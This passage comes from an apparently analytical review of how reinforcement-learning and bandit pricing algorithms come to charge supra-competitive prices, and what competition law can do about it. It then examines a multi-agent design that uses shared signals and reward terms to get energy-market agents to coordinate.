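Theory predicts that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows, and the index does fall. Calvano and colleagues note that it seems to fall more slowly than collusion does among people. Early laboratory experiments often found tacit collusion between two human sellers, rarely among three and almost never among four. Some later experiments found more collusion.

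Part of the decline comes from the size of the learning problem. A seller reaches a cell by chance alone only if its new price and every price it remembers were chosen at random. With the same exploration schedule, this happens 20 times per cell in the basic game, about once with three sellers, and about 0.05 times with four. Giving three sellers more time to explore and a lower learning rate restores about half of the lost profit.

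Giving the sellers longer memory lowers the index to 57% and makes most forced price cuts profitable, even though longer memory allows more elaborate punishments. The table of estimates is as large as with four sellers, so insufficient exploration is again a likely cause. But the punishment account does not easily explain why profits remain this far above the competitive level when undercutting is usually profitable. The same difficulty arises when a third seller comes and goes. Something besides effective deterrence must be keeping prices up in both versions, and it could also contribute to high prices in the basic game.

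### Sellers that take turns

Timo Klein studied Q-learning under a different order of play in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (2021). His two sellers take turns setting prices, as in a model that Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole published in 1988. Each seller keeps its price for two periods and chooses it based only on the rival's current price.

Klein's sellers also learn to earn more than they would under competition. When the list of possible prices is short, they often settle on a constant high price. As the list gets longer, they more often settle into cycles in which they gradually undercut each other until one raises its price sharply and the process starts again. A longer list has a milder effect in the game where sellers set prices simultaneously. Calvano and colleagues find that with 100 prices instead of 15, the profit index is still 70% and forced price cuts are unprofitable in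 99% of sessions.

Klein's result shows that high prices do not depend on both sellers moving at once. But taking turns may make coordination easier, because a seller's rival can't change its price immediately. Calvano and colleagues question how well this assumption fits pricing software, which can change prices very quickly.

### Genuine and spurious collusion

By 2023 other researchers, including John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes, had also found high prices among learning sellers that had no memory or gave no weight to future profit. Calvano and colleagues responded by distinguishing genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain the high prices by making it unprofitable to undercut a rival, from spurious collusion, in which undercutting would be profitable but the sellers have not learned this.

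They then asked when each kind occurs. Their test market has two identical products, a unit cost of 1 and buyers who will pay up to 2. With no memory, or with δ close to 0, the only equilibrium is to charge the lowest listed price above cost, about 1.07. They ran 1,000 simulations for each of two exploration methods.

One was the random exploration used in the 2020 study. Sellers without memory then almost always settled at a price of 1.07, and never more than one step above it. Sellers with memory also priced competitively when δ was low, but earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit when it was high enough. Forced price cuts showed that punishments supported these high prices.

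The other method, optimistic initialisation, involves no random choices. Every price starts with an estimate above its true value, so trying a price lowers its estimate and leads the seller to switch to another. Prices settled far above cost even when sellers had no memory or δ was close to 0, and sellers did not punish forced price cuts. Calvano and colleagues classify these prices, and Waltman and Kaymak's result, as spurious.

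A result in their 2020 appendix complicates this division. They also tested sellers in the original pricing game that started with high estimates and never explored at random. These sellers reached a profit index of 98%, and forced price cuts were unprofitable in 95% of sessions. The sellers' collusion looks genuine by the 2023 criterion. But the same method of exploration can keep prices high where punishment plays no part, so effective punishment does not prove that prices would have been low without it.

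### Why competition law needs the distinction

Competition law typically prohibits agreements between firms, and firms that keep prices high without an agreement usually escape it. Calvano and colleagues explain that authorities have tolerated this partly because they believe people find it extremely hard to collude without communicating, and partly because a remedy is difficult to devise. Learning programs cast doubt on the first reason, and they leave no messages or other evidence of an agreement.

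Some uses of pricing software don't raise this problem. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) distinguish programs that learn to collude on their own from those that only make it easier for firms to collude (*Algorithmic Collusion*). If managers agree on a price and use software to maintain it, for example, there is still an agreement for investigators to find.

When programs collude on their own, the cause of the high prices affects what is likely to happen next. The 2019 working paper describes spurious collusion as a sign that the programs are not smart enough and genuine collusion as a sign that they are, in a sense, "too smart". Better learning methods should make spurious collusion disappear but could make genuine collusion worse. The published article adds that firms would quickly abandon programs that were bad at maximising profit, so spurious collusion would seldom concern the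 authorities.

That last argument is open to doubt. Two programs that overlook the gain from undercutting earn more than two that discover it, so a firm that judges its software by profits might see no reason to replace it. Buyers would pay the same high price in either case.

Investigators can replay a pricing program's reactions, which they can't do with a human manager's. Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities and courts obtain a suspected firm's program and test it in a simulation of its industry. Harrington has suggested going further and testing pricing programs before firms may use them, much as regulators test new drugs. Either approach would need a way to distinguish a threat of punishment from a failure to learn, because a regulator that relied on high prices alone could treat badly trained programs as a cartel.

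## The view that high prices are a by-product of learning

Some researchers attribute high prices to errors in what the sellers learn, not to the threat of punishment. Much of their evidence comes from sellers that have no memory or give no weight to future profit. Each seller underestimates the profit from a lower price or overestimates the profit from a higher one, and the way it gathers data keeps it from correcting the error.

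### Learning only from the price just charged

In *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) simulated two sellers with identical products. Each unit costs 2 to supply, and buyers will pay up to 10. All buyers choose the cheaper seller, or split equally if the prices match. The sellers have no memory and a discount factor of 0, so each needs only one estimate for each of the 100 prices on its list. The competitive price is 2.03 or 2.13, because the gaps in the price list create two equilibria, and the monopoly price is 10.

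The experiment compares two ways of updating the estimates. Under asynchronous updating, which Calvano and colleagues also use, a seller revises only the estimate for the price it has just charged. Under synchronous updating, it also calculates what each of the other 99 prices would have earned against the rival's actual price, and revises every estimate. These counterfactual calculations require the seller to know the rival's price and how demand works.

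In 1,000 runs, sellers with synchronous updating always ended at a competitive price, after about 115 periods. Sellers with asynchronous updating took about 4,550 periods and ended above the competitive price every time. Their median price was 8.39, or about 0.8 on the collusion index.

The sellers explore through optimistic initialisation, with every profit estimate starting between 10 and 20, which is more than any price can earn. At some point both sellers charge the same price, and each earns more from half the market at that price than it expects to earn at any other. Both then keep charging that price. Their estimates for it approach the profit it earns, and their other estimates stop changing because neither seller charges those prices.

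At a shared price of 8.39, each seller earns about 3.2 per period. A seller that cut its price by one step, to 8.29, would win the whole market and earn about 6.3. But its estimate of the profit at 8.29 may come from periods when it sold nothing because its rival charged even less.

Asker and colleagues also prove two results for two sellers that optimize only for current profit. With synchronous updating, the sellers can settle only on prices that form a Nash equilibrium. With asynchronous updating and sufficiently varied starting estimates, they could settle at any price on the list. The proof doesn't show that high prices are likely, so the evidence for that comes from the simulations.

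The effect weakens quickly as the number of sellers grows. With asynchronous updating, prices ended above the competitive level in 71.5% of runs with three sellers, 19.9% with four and 0.1% with ten.

### A two-price example

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, use a version of this market that is small enough to work through by hand. Two sellers with no costs each charge either 2 or 0.5. Buyers want 3 units minus the lower of the two prices, and they buy from the cheaper seller or split equally. If both charge 2, for example, buyers want one unit, so each seller sells half a unit and earns 1. One seller's profits are:

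| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller charges 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Seller charges 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

Charging 0.5 earns more whatever the rival does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge 0.5. Both would earn more if they both charged 2.

Suppose that sellers A and B have no memory, a discount factor of 0 and a learning rate of 0.2. The Q-learning update then becomes:

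new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × profit

Suppose both sellers start by estimating that charging 2 earns 0.95 and charging 0.5 earns 1.10. In period 1 both charge 0.5 and earn 0.625, so the estimate for 0.5 falls to 0.8 × 1.10 + 0.2 × 0.625 = 1.005. That is still the higher estimate, so they charge 0.5 again in period 2, and the estimate falls to 0.929, which is below the 0.95 for charging 2. In period 3 both switch to 2 and earn 1, which raises the estimate for 2 to 0.960.

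Without exploration, both sellers now charge 2 forever. A seller would earn 1.25 by undercutting its rival at 0.5, but each seller's estimate for 0.5 stays at 0.929 because it last charged that price when its rival did too.

Now suppose that A charges 0.5 at random in period 5:

| Period | A's price | B's price | A's estimates for 2 and 0.5 | B's estimates for 2 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0.968, 0.929 | 0.968, 0.929 |
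| 5 | 0.5 (random) | 2 | 0.968, 0.993 | 0.774, 0.929 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.968, 0.920 | 0.774, 0.868 |
| 7 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.774, 0.920 | 0.774, 0.945 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.774, 0.861 | 0.774, 0.881 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.774, 0.814 | 0.774, 0.830 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.774, 0.776 | 0.774, 0.789 |
| 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.774, 0.746 | 0.774, 0.756 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 0.820, 0.746 | 0.820, 0.756 |

A's undercut earns 1.25, so A now prefers 0.5. B sells nothing in that period, lowers its estimate for 2 and also switches to 0.5. A tries once to return to 2 and fails. Both then charge 0.5 for four periods, and their estimates for that price fall. Their estimates for 2 don't change in those periods, because neither seller charges 2. In period 12 both sellers' estimates for 2 are again higher than their estimates for 0.5, so both return to 2 at the same time.

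These sellers react to the price cut only because they are still learning. They cannot remember the cut, so the short price war and the return to high prices are not punishment and forgiveness, though they look like it. A price war during training is therefore not evidence of a threat. If the sellers' policies were frozen in period 4, forcing A to cut its price would have no effect on B, so the example doesn't explain the impulse responses that Calvano and colleagues found in sellers with memory.

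Counterfactual updating breaks the pattern. Suppose both sellers begin to use it in period 3, when they first charge 2. Each calculates that 0.5 would have earned 1.25, and its estimate for 0.5 rises to 0.993, above its estimate of 0.960 for 2. In period 4 both charge 0.5, and each calculates that 2 would have earned nothing. The estimate for 2 drops to 0.768 and keeps falling towards 0, while the estimate for 0.5 approaches 0.625, so neither seller charges 2 again.

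### Errors that move together

Banchio and Mantegazza call this process spontaneous coupling. The sellers explore independently, but each one's profit depends on both prices, so their estimates become correlated and they charge the same price too often. As a result, each seller mostly compares its profit when both charge 2 with its profit when both charge 0.5, and seldom finds out what happens when only one changes its price.

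They analyse coupling in a simple investment game. Two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. At g = 1.8, both players receive $3.60 if they both invest and $2 if neither does. If only one invests, that player gets $1.80 and the other gets $3.80. Keeping the money pays more whatever the other player does, as charging 0.5 does in the pricing example.

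To make the learning process tractable, Banchio and Mantegazza study the limit in which updates become very frequent and very small, so that random fluctuations average out. They also assume that both players start with the same estimates. They prove that cooperation can then persist only if the exploration rate ε is below

1 − √((2 − g) / g)

At g = 1.8 this threshold is about 0.67. At or above it, the players always learn to keep their money. Below it, the starting estimates determine whether they learn to keep their money or reach a state in which they cooperate at least half the time. Studies of Q-learning in games usually set ε at 0.1 or lower, well inside the range where cooperation can persist.

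The threshold rises with g because a larger g makes the gain from defecting smaller relative to the gain from cooperating, so players must explore more to notice the gain from defecting. The discount factor doesn't appear in the formula, so patience has no effect on whether cooperation can persist in this model, whereas it is essential in Friedman's account.

Uneven learning sustains the coupling. While both players cooperate, they update the estimate for cooperating often and the estimate for defecting rarely. The reverse happens while both defect. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that a player that updates all its estimates at the same rate will learn its dominant action if it has one. Their theorem covers synchronous updating, so it also explains why counterfactual calculations restored competition in the simulations by Asker and colleagues.

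When starting estimates differ, the equations behave chaotically, and Banchio and Mantegazza rely on simulations, which show similar average behaviour. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) objects that a limit without randomness cannot explain the recurring, irregular price movements that appear in simulations. The theory is therefore more useful for identifying when coupling can occur than for describing individual runs.

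### How much exploration would be enough

Whether exploration brings high prices down depends on which price a seller tries and when, not just on how often it explores. In the two-price example, A's random cut in period 5 led only to a brief price war. If B had instead tried charging 2 at random in period 11, while A charged 0.5, B would have earned nothing and lowered its estimate for 2 to 0.620. Charging 0.5 alongside A earns 0.625, so B would have had no reason to return to 2.

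Asker and colleagues tested random exploration in their 100-price market. They let the sellers explore for twice as long as the original sellers had taken to settle, then stopped exploration and waited for prices to settle again. Exploration lowered prices only to a limited extent. It also costs a real firm money, because the firm has to charge prices it expects to be unprofitable.

It worked much better to give the sellers one basic fact about demand, which is that people buy less of a product as its price rises. A seller that sold 10 units at a price of 6 can then infer that it would have sold at least 10 at a price of 5. If its estimate for 5 implies fewer sales, it raises the estimate. If its estimate for a price above 6 implies more than 10 sales, it lowers the estimate. This requires only the seller's own costs and sales, not its rival's price.

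*Artificial Intelligence* (Abada and Lambin, 2020) studies insufficient exploration in a market for a storable good, applied to batteries. A few independent learners buy and sell energy, seeing only past market prices and their own payoffs. They quickly reach outcomes that look collusive, which Abada and Lambin attribute to imperfect exploration rather than sophisticated strategies.

A battery owner makes money by buying energy when it is cheap and selling it when it is expensive. Its trades narrow the difference between the two prices, so owners as a group can earn more by trading less. An owner that has rarely traded more while others held back may not know that doing so would raise its own profit. Exploration is also harder than in the pricing game, because selling energy now leaves less to sell later. An owner has to try an action at different charge levels and observe the later consequences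 to learn what it is worth.

In a local energy market, such restraint could look like consideration for the grid even if it came from poor learning and left other users paying high prices at peak times.

### Demand models that leave out the rival

Some pricing programs analyse their sales as if they had no competitors. Suppose that each of two firms has no costs and sells 1 − p + r/2 units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's. The competitive price is 2/3 and the monopoly price is 1. If the rival's price stays at 2/3 while a firm varies its own, the firm finds that it sells 4/3 − p, and its most profitable price is 2/3. If the rival's price always happens to equal p, the firm finds that it sells 1 − p/2, and its most profitable price appears to be 1.

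When a firm raises its price and its rival's price rises too, the firm loses fewer customers than it would if the rival's price stayed the same. A firm that ignores its rival concludes that buyers are not very sensitive to price. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. This bias leads to high prices only if the firms' prices move together, so any explanation of this kind needs a reason why independent programs would become correlated.

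Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, show how this can happen with bandit algorithms, which treat each price as an option with an unknown average profit. Their sellers use the upper confidence bound (UCB) method. In period t, it picks the price with the highest value of

average profit so far + √(2 ln t / number of times tried)

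The second term favours prices that the seller has rarely tried, so the seller explores by rule, not at random. Hansen and colleagues prove that if two sellers use UCB, choose between two prices and face demand without random variation, their prices match in every period from the third onwards. The share of periods in which they charge the low price also shrinks towards zero.

The proof starts from UCB's rule of trying each price once before repeating either. If the sellers try the prices in the same order, both record the profits from matching prices. If they try them in opposite orders, each records one period of undercutting and one of being undercut. Either way, their records are identical after two periods, so the formula gives both the same price from then on. With no further undercutting, they learn that charging the high price together earns more than charging the low price together.

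Random demand can break this symmetry. Hansen and colleagues varied the amount of noise in the sellers' profits in simulations with 91 possible prices, a competitive price of 0.40 and a monopoly price of 0.80. The median price was 0.47 with the most noise and 0.75 with the least. The two sellers' prices were within one cent of each other in 3% of the noisiest runs and 69% of the least noisy. When the sellers instead explored at random 1% of the time, prices stayed at 0.41 or 0.42 regardless of the noise level.

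*Naive Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) finds that small differences between sellers, or a little randomness in how UCB breaks ties, may not be enough to prevent high prices. But the result doesn't extend to all bandit methods. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, cite earlier proofs that some widely used ones converge to competitive prices.

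Hansen and colleagues also examined the prices of 830 products on Amazon, using the variation in new reviews as a rough measure of how unpredictable demand was. Where demand seemed steadiest, the top two sellers' prices were more correlated and were higher relative to other sellers' prices. The simulations predict this pattern, but the data don't show which sellers used algorithms or what their costs were.

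#### Estimating demand from past sales

Baek and colleagues study firms that fit a straight line to their own past prices and sales, charge the price that looks most profitable, add the result to the data and repeat. This procedure is closer to ordinary business practice than Q-learning is. Each firm begins with a period of random prices, which it chooses independently of the others, so the initial data contain no correlation between firms' prices that could mislead them.

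The firms' prices become correlated once the firms start to optimise. In the example above, suppose both firms initially charge about 0.5 on average. Each firm correctly calculates from its first fitted line that it should charge about 0.625, so both raise their prices at once. The next lines are fitted to data that include this joint increase, which makes buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. The firms raise their prices again and eventually pass the competitive price of 2/3.

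The main theorem assumes identical firms, linear demand, and periods of exploration and optimisation that both grow very long. Prices end above the competitive level if every firm's average initial price is above its best response to the others' averages, or if every firm's is below it. In the second case, prices take some time to rise past the competitive level. In the example, initial averages of 0.75 and 0.85 meet the first condition, since the best responses are about 0.71 and 0.69.

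Another theorem covers firms whose initial prices have the same average, in the limit where those prices vary very little and the firms optimise for a very long time. If the average is below the competitive price or above the monopoly price, prices converge to the monopoly price, or to the highest price allowed if that is lower. If the average is between the competitive and monopoly prices, prices stay where they started. More initial variation brings prices closer to the competitive level, because it gives each firm more data in which its rivals' prices don't move with its own. In simulations based on Boston's rental market, prices also rose above the competitive benchmark over shorter periods and with more realistic demand.

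#### Whether sellers would keep ignoring rivals

Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, also study sellers that fit demand lines without using their rivals' prices, but these sellers keep exploring with small random price changes while they optimise. Demand is linear with random noise. If exploration fades, but slowly enough for the noise to average out, each seller's long-run average price settles at one of many possible levels, some near the competitive price and some near the monopoly price, and the level can differ between runs. If exploration continues at a constant rate, prices converge to the competitive level.

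High prices also depend on the sellers exploring at similar rates. In simulations, most runs with equal rates ended above the competitive price, but prices clustered around the competitive level when one seller explored much more than the other. The seller that explores much more also learns to respond well to its rivals, while the others generally continue to earn less than they would with their best responses. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller therefore has a reason to explore more than its rivals, which eventually pushes all of them towards constant exploration and competitive prices.

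Wu and Zeevi also compare sellers that ignore rivals' prices with sellers that include them in their demand models. When a market has both types, prices converge to the competitive level and the sellers that include rivals' prices earn more. Wu and Zeevi conclude that each seller is better off including rivals' prices, whatever the others do. This conclusion depends on sellers that ignore their rivals trying to explore more than each other. If two such sellers kept their exploration low and equal, they could both earn more than competitive profits and might see no reason to change.

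### Where the two accounts make different predictions

Only the by-product account allows for high prices among sellers that care solely about current profit. Asker and colleagues found high prices among such sellers, but in tests by Calvano and colleagues, prices fell almost to the competitive level when sellers were short-sighted or had no memory.

Differences in exploration may account for these conflicting results. Under Banchio and Mantegazza's theorem, both competitive and cooperative outcomes are possible when exploration is low, depending on the sellers' estimates. Calvano and colleagues' sellers start by choosing prices purely at random, so sellers without memory may learn the value of undercutting before exploration becomes rare. Asker and colleagues' sellers start with inflated estimates and never explore at random, so they can settle at a high price without learning the value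 of undercutting. Calvano and colleagues' 2023 distinction between genuine and spurious collusion also separates results from these two exploration methods.

If high prices are a by-product of learning, they should also depend on how the sellers learn. In the studies above, the amount of exploration, the noise in demand and the choice of bandit algorithm all change prices substantially. But the profit index in the basic pricing game stayed high for every combination of learning rate and exploration schedule that Calvano and colleagues tested, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that high prices depend on a narrow range of settings. All of those combinations used asynchronous updating, however, so they don't test whether better feedback would lower prices.

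Asker and colleagues tested this with sellers that remember past prices and value future profits. Counterfactual updating lowered prices significantly, but not to the competitive level. Part of the remaining increase above that level resembles the effect of a trigger strategy. Asker and colleagues compared these sellers with others that couldn't react to past prices, and conclude that a significant part of the increase is unrelated to punishment.

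Counterfactual updating is also less complete when sellers value the future. A seller can calculate what a lower price would have earned this period, but later profits depend on how both sellers behave after the cut. If the sellers never reach that situation, their estimates of its value stay out of date. Learned retaliation and errors in learning can therefore both keep prices high in the same market, so the result supports neither account alone.

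### What buyers pay and what a regulator could do

Buyers pay the same high price whatever its cause. Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling a form of collusion, although it involves no punishment, because its outcomes can look just like those of firms that do punish each other. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, by Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, shows that prices can also rise above the competitive level without threats when one seller uses a capable learning algorithm and the other optimises against it. A legal test based only on threats would miss these cases.

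One alternative is to measure regret, the extra profit that a seller would have earned by charging the best single price throughout, given the prices its rivals charged. In the two-price example, sellers that settle at 2 each earn 1 per period but could have earned 1.25 by charging 0.5, so their regret is 0.25 per period. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews methods that guarantee that regret shrinks towards zero over time. Always choosing the option with the best past results, a method related to Q-learning without memory, does not guarantee this.

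The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. Abada and Lambin suggest that a regulator could intervene while the algorithms are learning. Banchio and Mantegazza propose that the operator of an online market give sellers enough feedback to work out what they would have earned from other choices. If this feedback included rivals' prices, it could correct the errors of sellers without memory, but it would also give sellers with memory the information they need to retaliate.

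## The view that cooperation can be designed with shared signals and rewards

Banchio and Mantegazza want market operators to give sellers more information so that they compete. Engineers who work on local energy markets also change what learning agents observe, but they want the agents to cooperate. They choose the agents' information and rewards in advance, so that an agent pursuing its own reward also helps keep the grid in balance.

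### Why prices alone may not spread demand

Suppose eight battery owners each need 60 kWh overnight, and the line serving them can carry 300 kWh per hour. If electricity is cheapest at 2 a.m., eight independent learners may all choose that hour and try to draw 480 kWh. If half of them waited until 3 a.m., the load would be only 240 kWh in each hour, but no owner has a reason to wait. If the price at 2 a.m. then rises, all eight may move to 3 a.m. and overload the line at that hour.

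Salazar-Peña and colleagues call this the avalanche effect. They take it from earlier studies and do not test whether it occurs in their own simulator by training agents on prices alone. *Transactive Local Energy Markets Enable Community-Level Resource Coordination Using Individual Rewards* (May and Musilek, 2024) cites other work in which local market trading worsened grid conditions. This can happen because the market rewards the wrong behaviour or the agents follow poor strategies.

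Salazar-Peña and colleagues propose publishing the same figures about the market and the grid to every agent and letting each one learn how to respond. They aim to avoid the problems of two alternatives. A central controller could assign each battery an hour, but it would need every owner's private data. The owners could negotiate in pairs, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of owners, from 28 for 8 owners to 4,950 for 100.

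### Coordination through traces

The biologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined the word "stigmergy" in 1959 to describe how termites build a nest without instructions, each responding to what the others have built. Ants do something similar when they follow and strengthen the scent trails that other ants leave to food. In both cases an animal changes the environment, and the change affects what the next animal does.

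In an energy market, an agent that buys a lot of energy raises the price and the load on the lines, and the other agents observe the new figures before they place their next orders. A battery owner that observes heavy congestion should usually wait, unlike an ant, which should follow a strong trail. The agents have to learn this response from their rewards.

Each agent in the design by Salazar-Peña and colleagues observes 42 figures every hour:

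- Sixteen describe the market. They include the time of day, the last clearing price, the operator's buying and selling prices, and how much energy the agents traded with each other and with the operator.
- Sixteen describe the agent itself, including its generation, demand, average profit, reputation and battery charge. Most of these are private.
- Ten summarise the whole system: the value of all trades, the volume traded, the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices, price volatility, the imbalance between supply and demand, average congestion, the coordination score, the stability of trading volumes, the local share of trade, and the share of available flexibility in use.

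The system-wide figures are meant to make the other agents' learning less confusing to each agent. An agent that sees only a low price cannot tell whether its neighbours have started charging at the same time. If it also sees congestion, it can learn to charge when both are low and to wait when only the price is low. Salazar-Peña and colleagues argue that this makes each agent's environment nearly stationary, even though its neighbours are still learning.

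However, all the agents receive the same congestion figure, and it describes the previous hour. In the battery example, all eight owners could see that the line was overloaded and hold back together, then see that it was empty and return together. To spread their demand, they have to respond differently to the same figure. They might do so because their batteries hold different amounts of energy, they need energy at different times, or their policies are partly random.

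The congestion figure is also an average over all the lines. If one of 33 lines is full and the rest are at 20% of capacity, the average is about 22%. An agent that observes this figure can't tell that a line is full, or whether its own trade would use it.

Agents may also be able to manipulate the signals. Salazar-Peña and colleagues note that in other reputation systems, a participant can earn a good score through many small trades and then default on a large one, or collude with others to inflate their scores. They recommend weighting each action by its importance, so that many small trades cannot outweigh one serious failure.

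### What the reward pays for

Observing congestion gives an agent no reason to reduce it. The reward in *MARLEM*, which Salazar-Peña and colleagues also use, supplies the reason:

R = base × (1 + f_coop × f_contrib) − penalty for trading with the operator − penalty for unmet demand

The base reward is a weighted sum of five parts. One is the agent's trading profit. Another rewards the agent for reducing the grid's imbalance, by buying when there is a surplus or selling when there is a shortage. The other three reward it for using its equipment fully, completing trades (more for trades with other agents than with the operator), and keeping the market stable.

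The cooperation factor, f_coop, is the same for every agent. It combines several of the system-wide figures and rises when the market and grid are in good condition. The contribution factor, f_contrib, measures how much the agent helped, based on its effect on the imbalance, prices and the volume of local trade. The agent's bonus is the product of the two factors, so it depends on both the state of the system and the agent's own contribution.

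The penalty for trading with the operator grows with the grid's imbalance. The last penalty applies when an agent fails to obtain the energy it needs.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that the local market is short of energy and an agent sells 40 kWh from its battery. Its base is 10 points, made up of 6 for profit, 2 for reducing the shortage and 2 for the remaining parts. The cooperation factor is 0.8, the contribution factor is 0.5, and the agent loses 1 point for a small trade with the operator. Its reward is

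R = 10 × (1 + 0.8 × 0.5) − 1 − 0 = 13

If the agent made an equally profitable sale during a surplus, it would not earn the 2 points for reducing the shortage. If its contribution factor also fell to 0.1, its reward would be 8 × (1 + 0.8 × 0.1) − 1 = 7.64, which is 5.36 points less than it earned by helping the grid.

Without the cooperation bonus, the two rewards would be 10 − 1 = 9 and 8 − 1 = 7, so the agent would still gain 2 points by selling during the shortage. The base reward is itself designed to encourage cooperation, because it gives points for reducing imbalance. In the pricing game, a seller that keeps its price high gives up profit now and must rely on its rival's later behaviour to make up for it. An energy agent, by contrast, can give up some profit and receive points for it in the same hour, so it needs neither patience nor a threat of punishment.

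The shared factor alone gives an agent little reason to help. In an experiment by Salazar-Peña and colleagues, the grid's capacity is 1,800 kW, so a sale of 40 kWh in one hour changes the imbalance by only about 2% of capacity (40 / 1,800). Even if the cooperation factor depended on nothing else, this change would add only about 0.1 points to the reward in the example. An agent would struggle to detect such a small effect while seven others were also changing the grid. This is the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of determining how much one agent's action contributed to a joint result. The contribution factor and the base reward both address it by rewarding each agent for its own effect.

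The formula could also have unwanted effects. Because the bonus multiplies the base, the same contribution earns more for an agent that is already doing well. If the base is negative, a positive bonus lowers the reward. The cooperation factor also depends partly on a figure the researchers call social welfare, which is the sum of price times quantity over all trades. Economists usually measure welfare as what the energy is worth to buyers minus what it costs to supply, so the price cancels out. Under the simulator's definition, the same trades at higher prices count as higher welfare, so agents could raise their bonus by pushing prices up.

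### Nine versions of the same market

Salazar-Peña and colleagues tested the design with eight agents: a small factory, a hospital, a university campus, a shopping mall, a residential complex, an apartment building, a solar farm and a parking lot with solar generation. Their capacities range from 75 to 180 kW, and every agent has a battery. The agents complement each other, since the solar farm and parking lot generate the most energy at midday, while the housing needs the most in the morning and evening.

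The agents trade on a standard 34-node test network. Each episode covers one day in 24 hourly rounds, and the agents' forecasts of generation and demand can be wrong by up to 30%. The researchers trained the agents with one central policy, with a central critic used only in training, and through independent learning, and combined each of these with three learning algorithms:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes actions more likely if they turned out better than expected, but limits how far the policy can change in one update. It learns only from data that the current policy has produced, and then discards them.
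- Asynchronous PPO (APPO) collects data from several copies of the market while it updates the policy. Some of the data therefore come from slightly older versions of the policy, and a correction called V-trace adjusts their influence.
- Soft actor-critic (SAC) aims for a high reward but also for varied actions, which keeps the agent exploring. It stores past experience and reuses it many times.

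Each of the nine combinations ran for 10,000 episodes. For each one, the researchers trained ten copies with different settings, and regularly replaced weak copies with modified versions of strong ones. The average reward per episode was as follows, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Algorithm | Central policy | Central critic in training | Independent learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,099.4 (44.8) | 3,004.8 (49.1) | 2,742.5 (431.5) |
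| APPO | 3,143.9 (97.9) | 3,096.5 (64.6) | 2,998.0 (431.4) |
| SAC | 3,139.8 (93.4) | 3,158.2 (42.5) | 54.5 (215.8) |

Independent learners earned 95% as much as a central policy with APPO, 88% with PPO, and less than 2% with SAC. Salazar-Peña and colleagues describe the gap for APPO as less than 1%, but they compare the highest rewards, 3,243.5 and 3,272.1, and at one point call the lower figure a mean. Highest rewards are a poor guide to usual performance here, because the rewards of independent APPO agents varied more than four times as much as those of the central policy. Some of this variation may come from low rewards early in training.

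SAC with a central critic has the highest average in the table, above every central policy, even though a central policy has more information and controls every agent. The central results are therefore a benchmark, not an upper bound.

All nine combinations used the same random seed, which gave them the same conditions, but the ranking might not hold under others. The training method overwrites weak copies with strong ones, so the ten copies are not independent repeats. The 4-point difference between APPO and SAC under central control means little on this evidence. SAC's collapse under independent learning is a far larger effect, but one seed can't show how often it would happen.

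#### Explanations that remain untested

Salazar-Peña and colleagues attribute SAC's collapse to its preference for varied actions. If all eight agents act partly at random and no central critic accounts for the others' actions, each agent's surroundings become too unpredictable to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by training independent SAC agents with less randomness.

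Other features of SAC could have contributed. It reuses past experience, which becomes outdated as the neighbours change their policies. The researchers also set SAC's target for randomness differently, using all eight agents' combined actions with a central policy or critic but only one agent's actions under independent learning.

They credit APPO's success to V-trace and to the varied data it collects in parallel, which they think stop agents from adapting too closely to their neighbours' current behaviour. They argue that PPO did worse because its small updates kept it from discovering more complex strategies. They report no direct test of either explanation, such as a run of APPO without V-trace.

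The role of the shared signals is also untested. Salazar-Peña and colleagues conclude that the signals are sufficient for agents to coordinate, but all nine combinations include both the signals and the rewards for helping the grid. SAC's collapse shows that the two together are not enough for at least one algorithm. The researchers would need to train the same agents with and without the signals, and with and without the grid terms in the reward, to find out what each contributes.

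They also propose to measure how closely agents' actions follow the signals over time. A strong correlation would not prove that the signals guide the agents, because prices, congestion, solar output and demand all follow the same daily cycle. An agent that had learned only to respond to the time of day could produce the same correlation.

### Clusters of neighbouring traders

Salazar-Peña and colleagues also mapped who traded with whom. They used APPO for the central policy and for independent learning, and SAC for the design with a central critic. Under the central policy, nearly all agents traded with each other, and the solar farm and the shopping mall served as hubs. With a central critic, the hubs remained but the smaller agents traded less among themselves. Independent learners formed separate clusters with others close to them on the network and made very few long-distance trades.

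The researchers explain the clusters as a response to congestion penalties. An agent that cannot check whether a distant route is clear learns to trade with its neighbours, because those trades are less likely to overload a line. The average congestion figure would not help the agent much with this, however, since it does not show which line is busy.

Energy losses and the operator's fees also make distant trades costly, and by default *MARLEM* discounts trades between agents in the same zone. If these costs also applied to the central policy, they cannot fully explain the clusters, because that policy still arranged trades across the whole network.

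Agents that name each other as partners get priority, which suggests another explanation. A central policy can choose for both agents at once, while independent learners have to find each other by trial and error and may settle for a nearby partner with whom trading is cheap. Removing the congestion signal and penalties while keeping the other costs of distance would show whether congestion matters.

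Salazar-Peña and colleagues also leave some doubt about which agents were neighbours. They place the factory at node 840 in one part of the article and at node 800 in another, and they swap the positions of the solar farm and parking lot.

### Agents that minimise only their own bills

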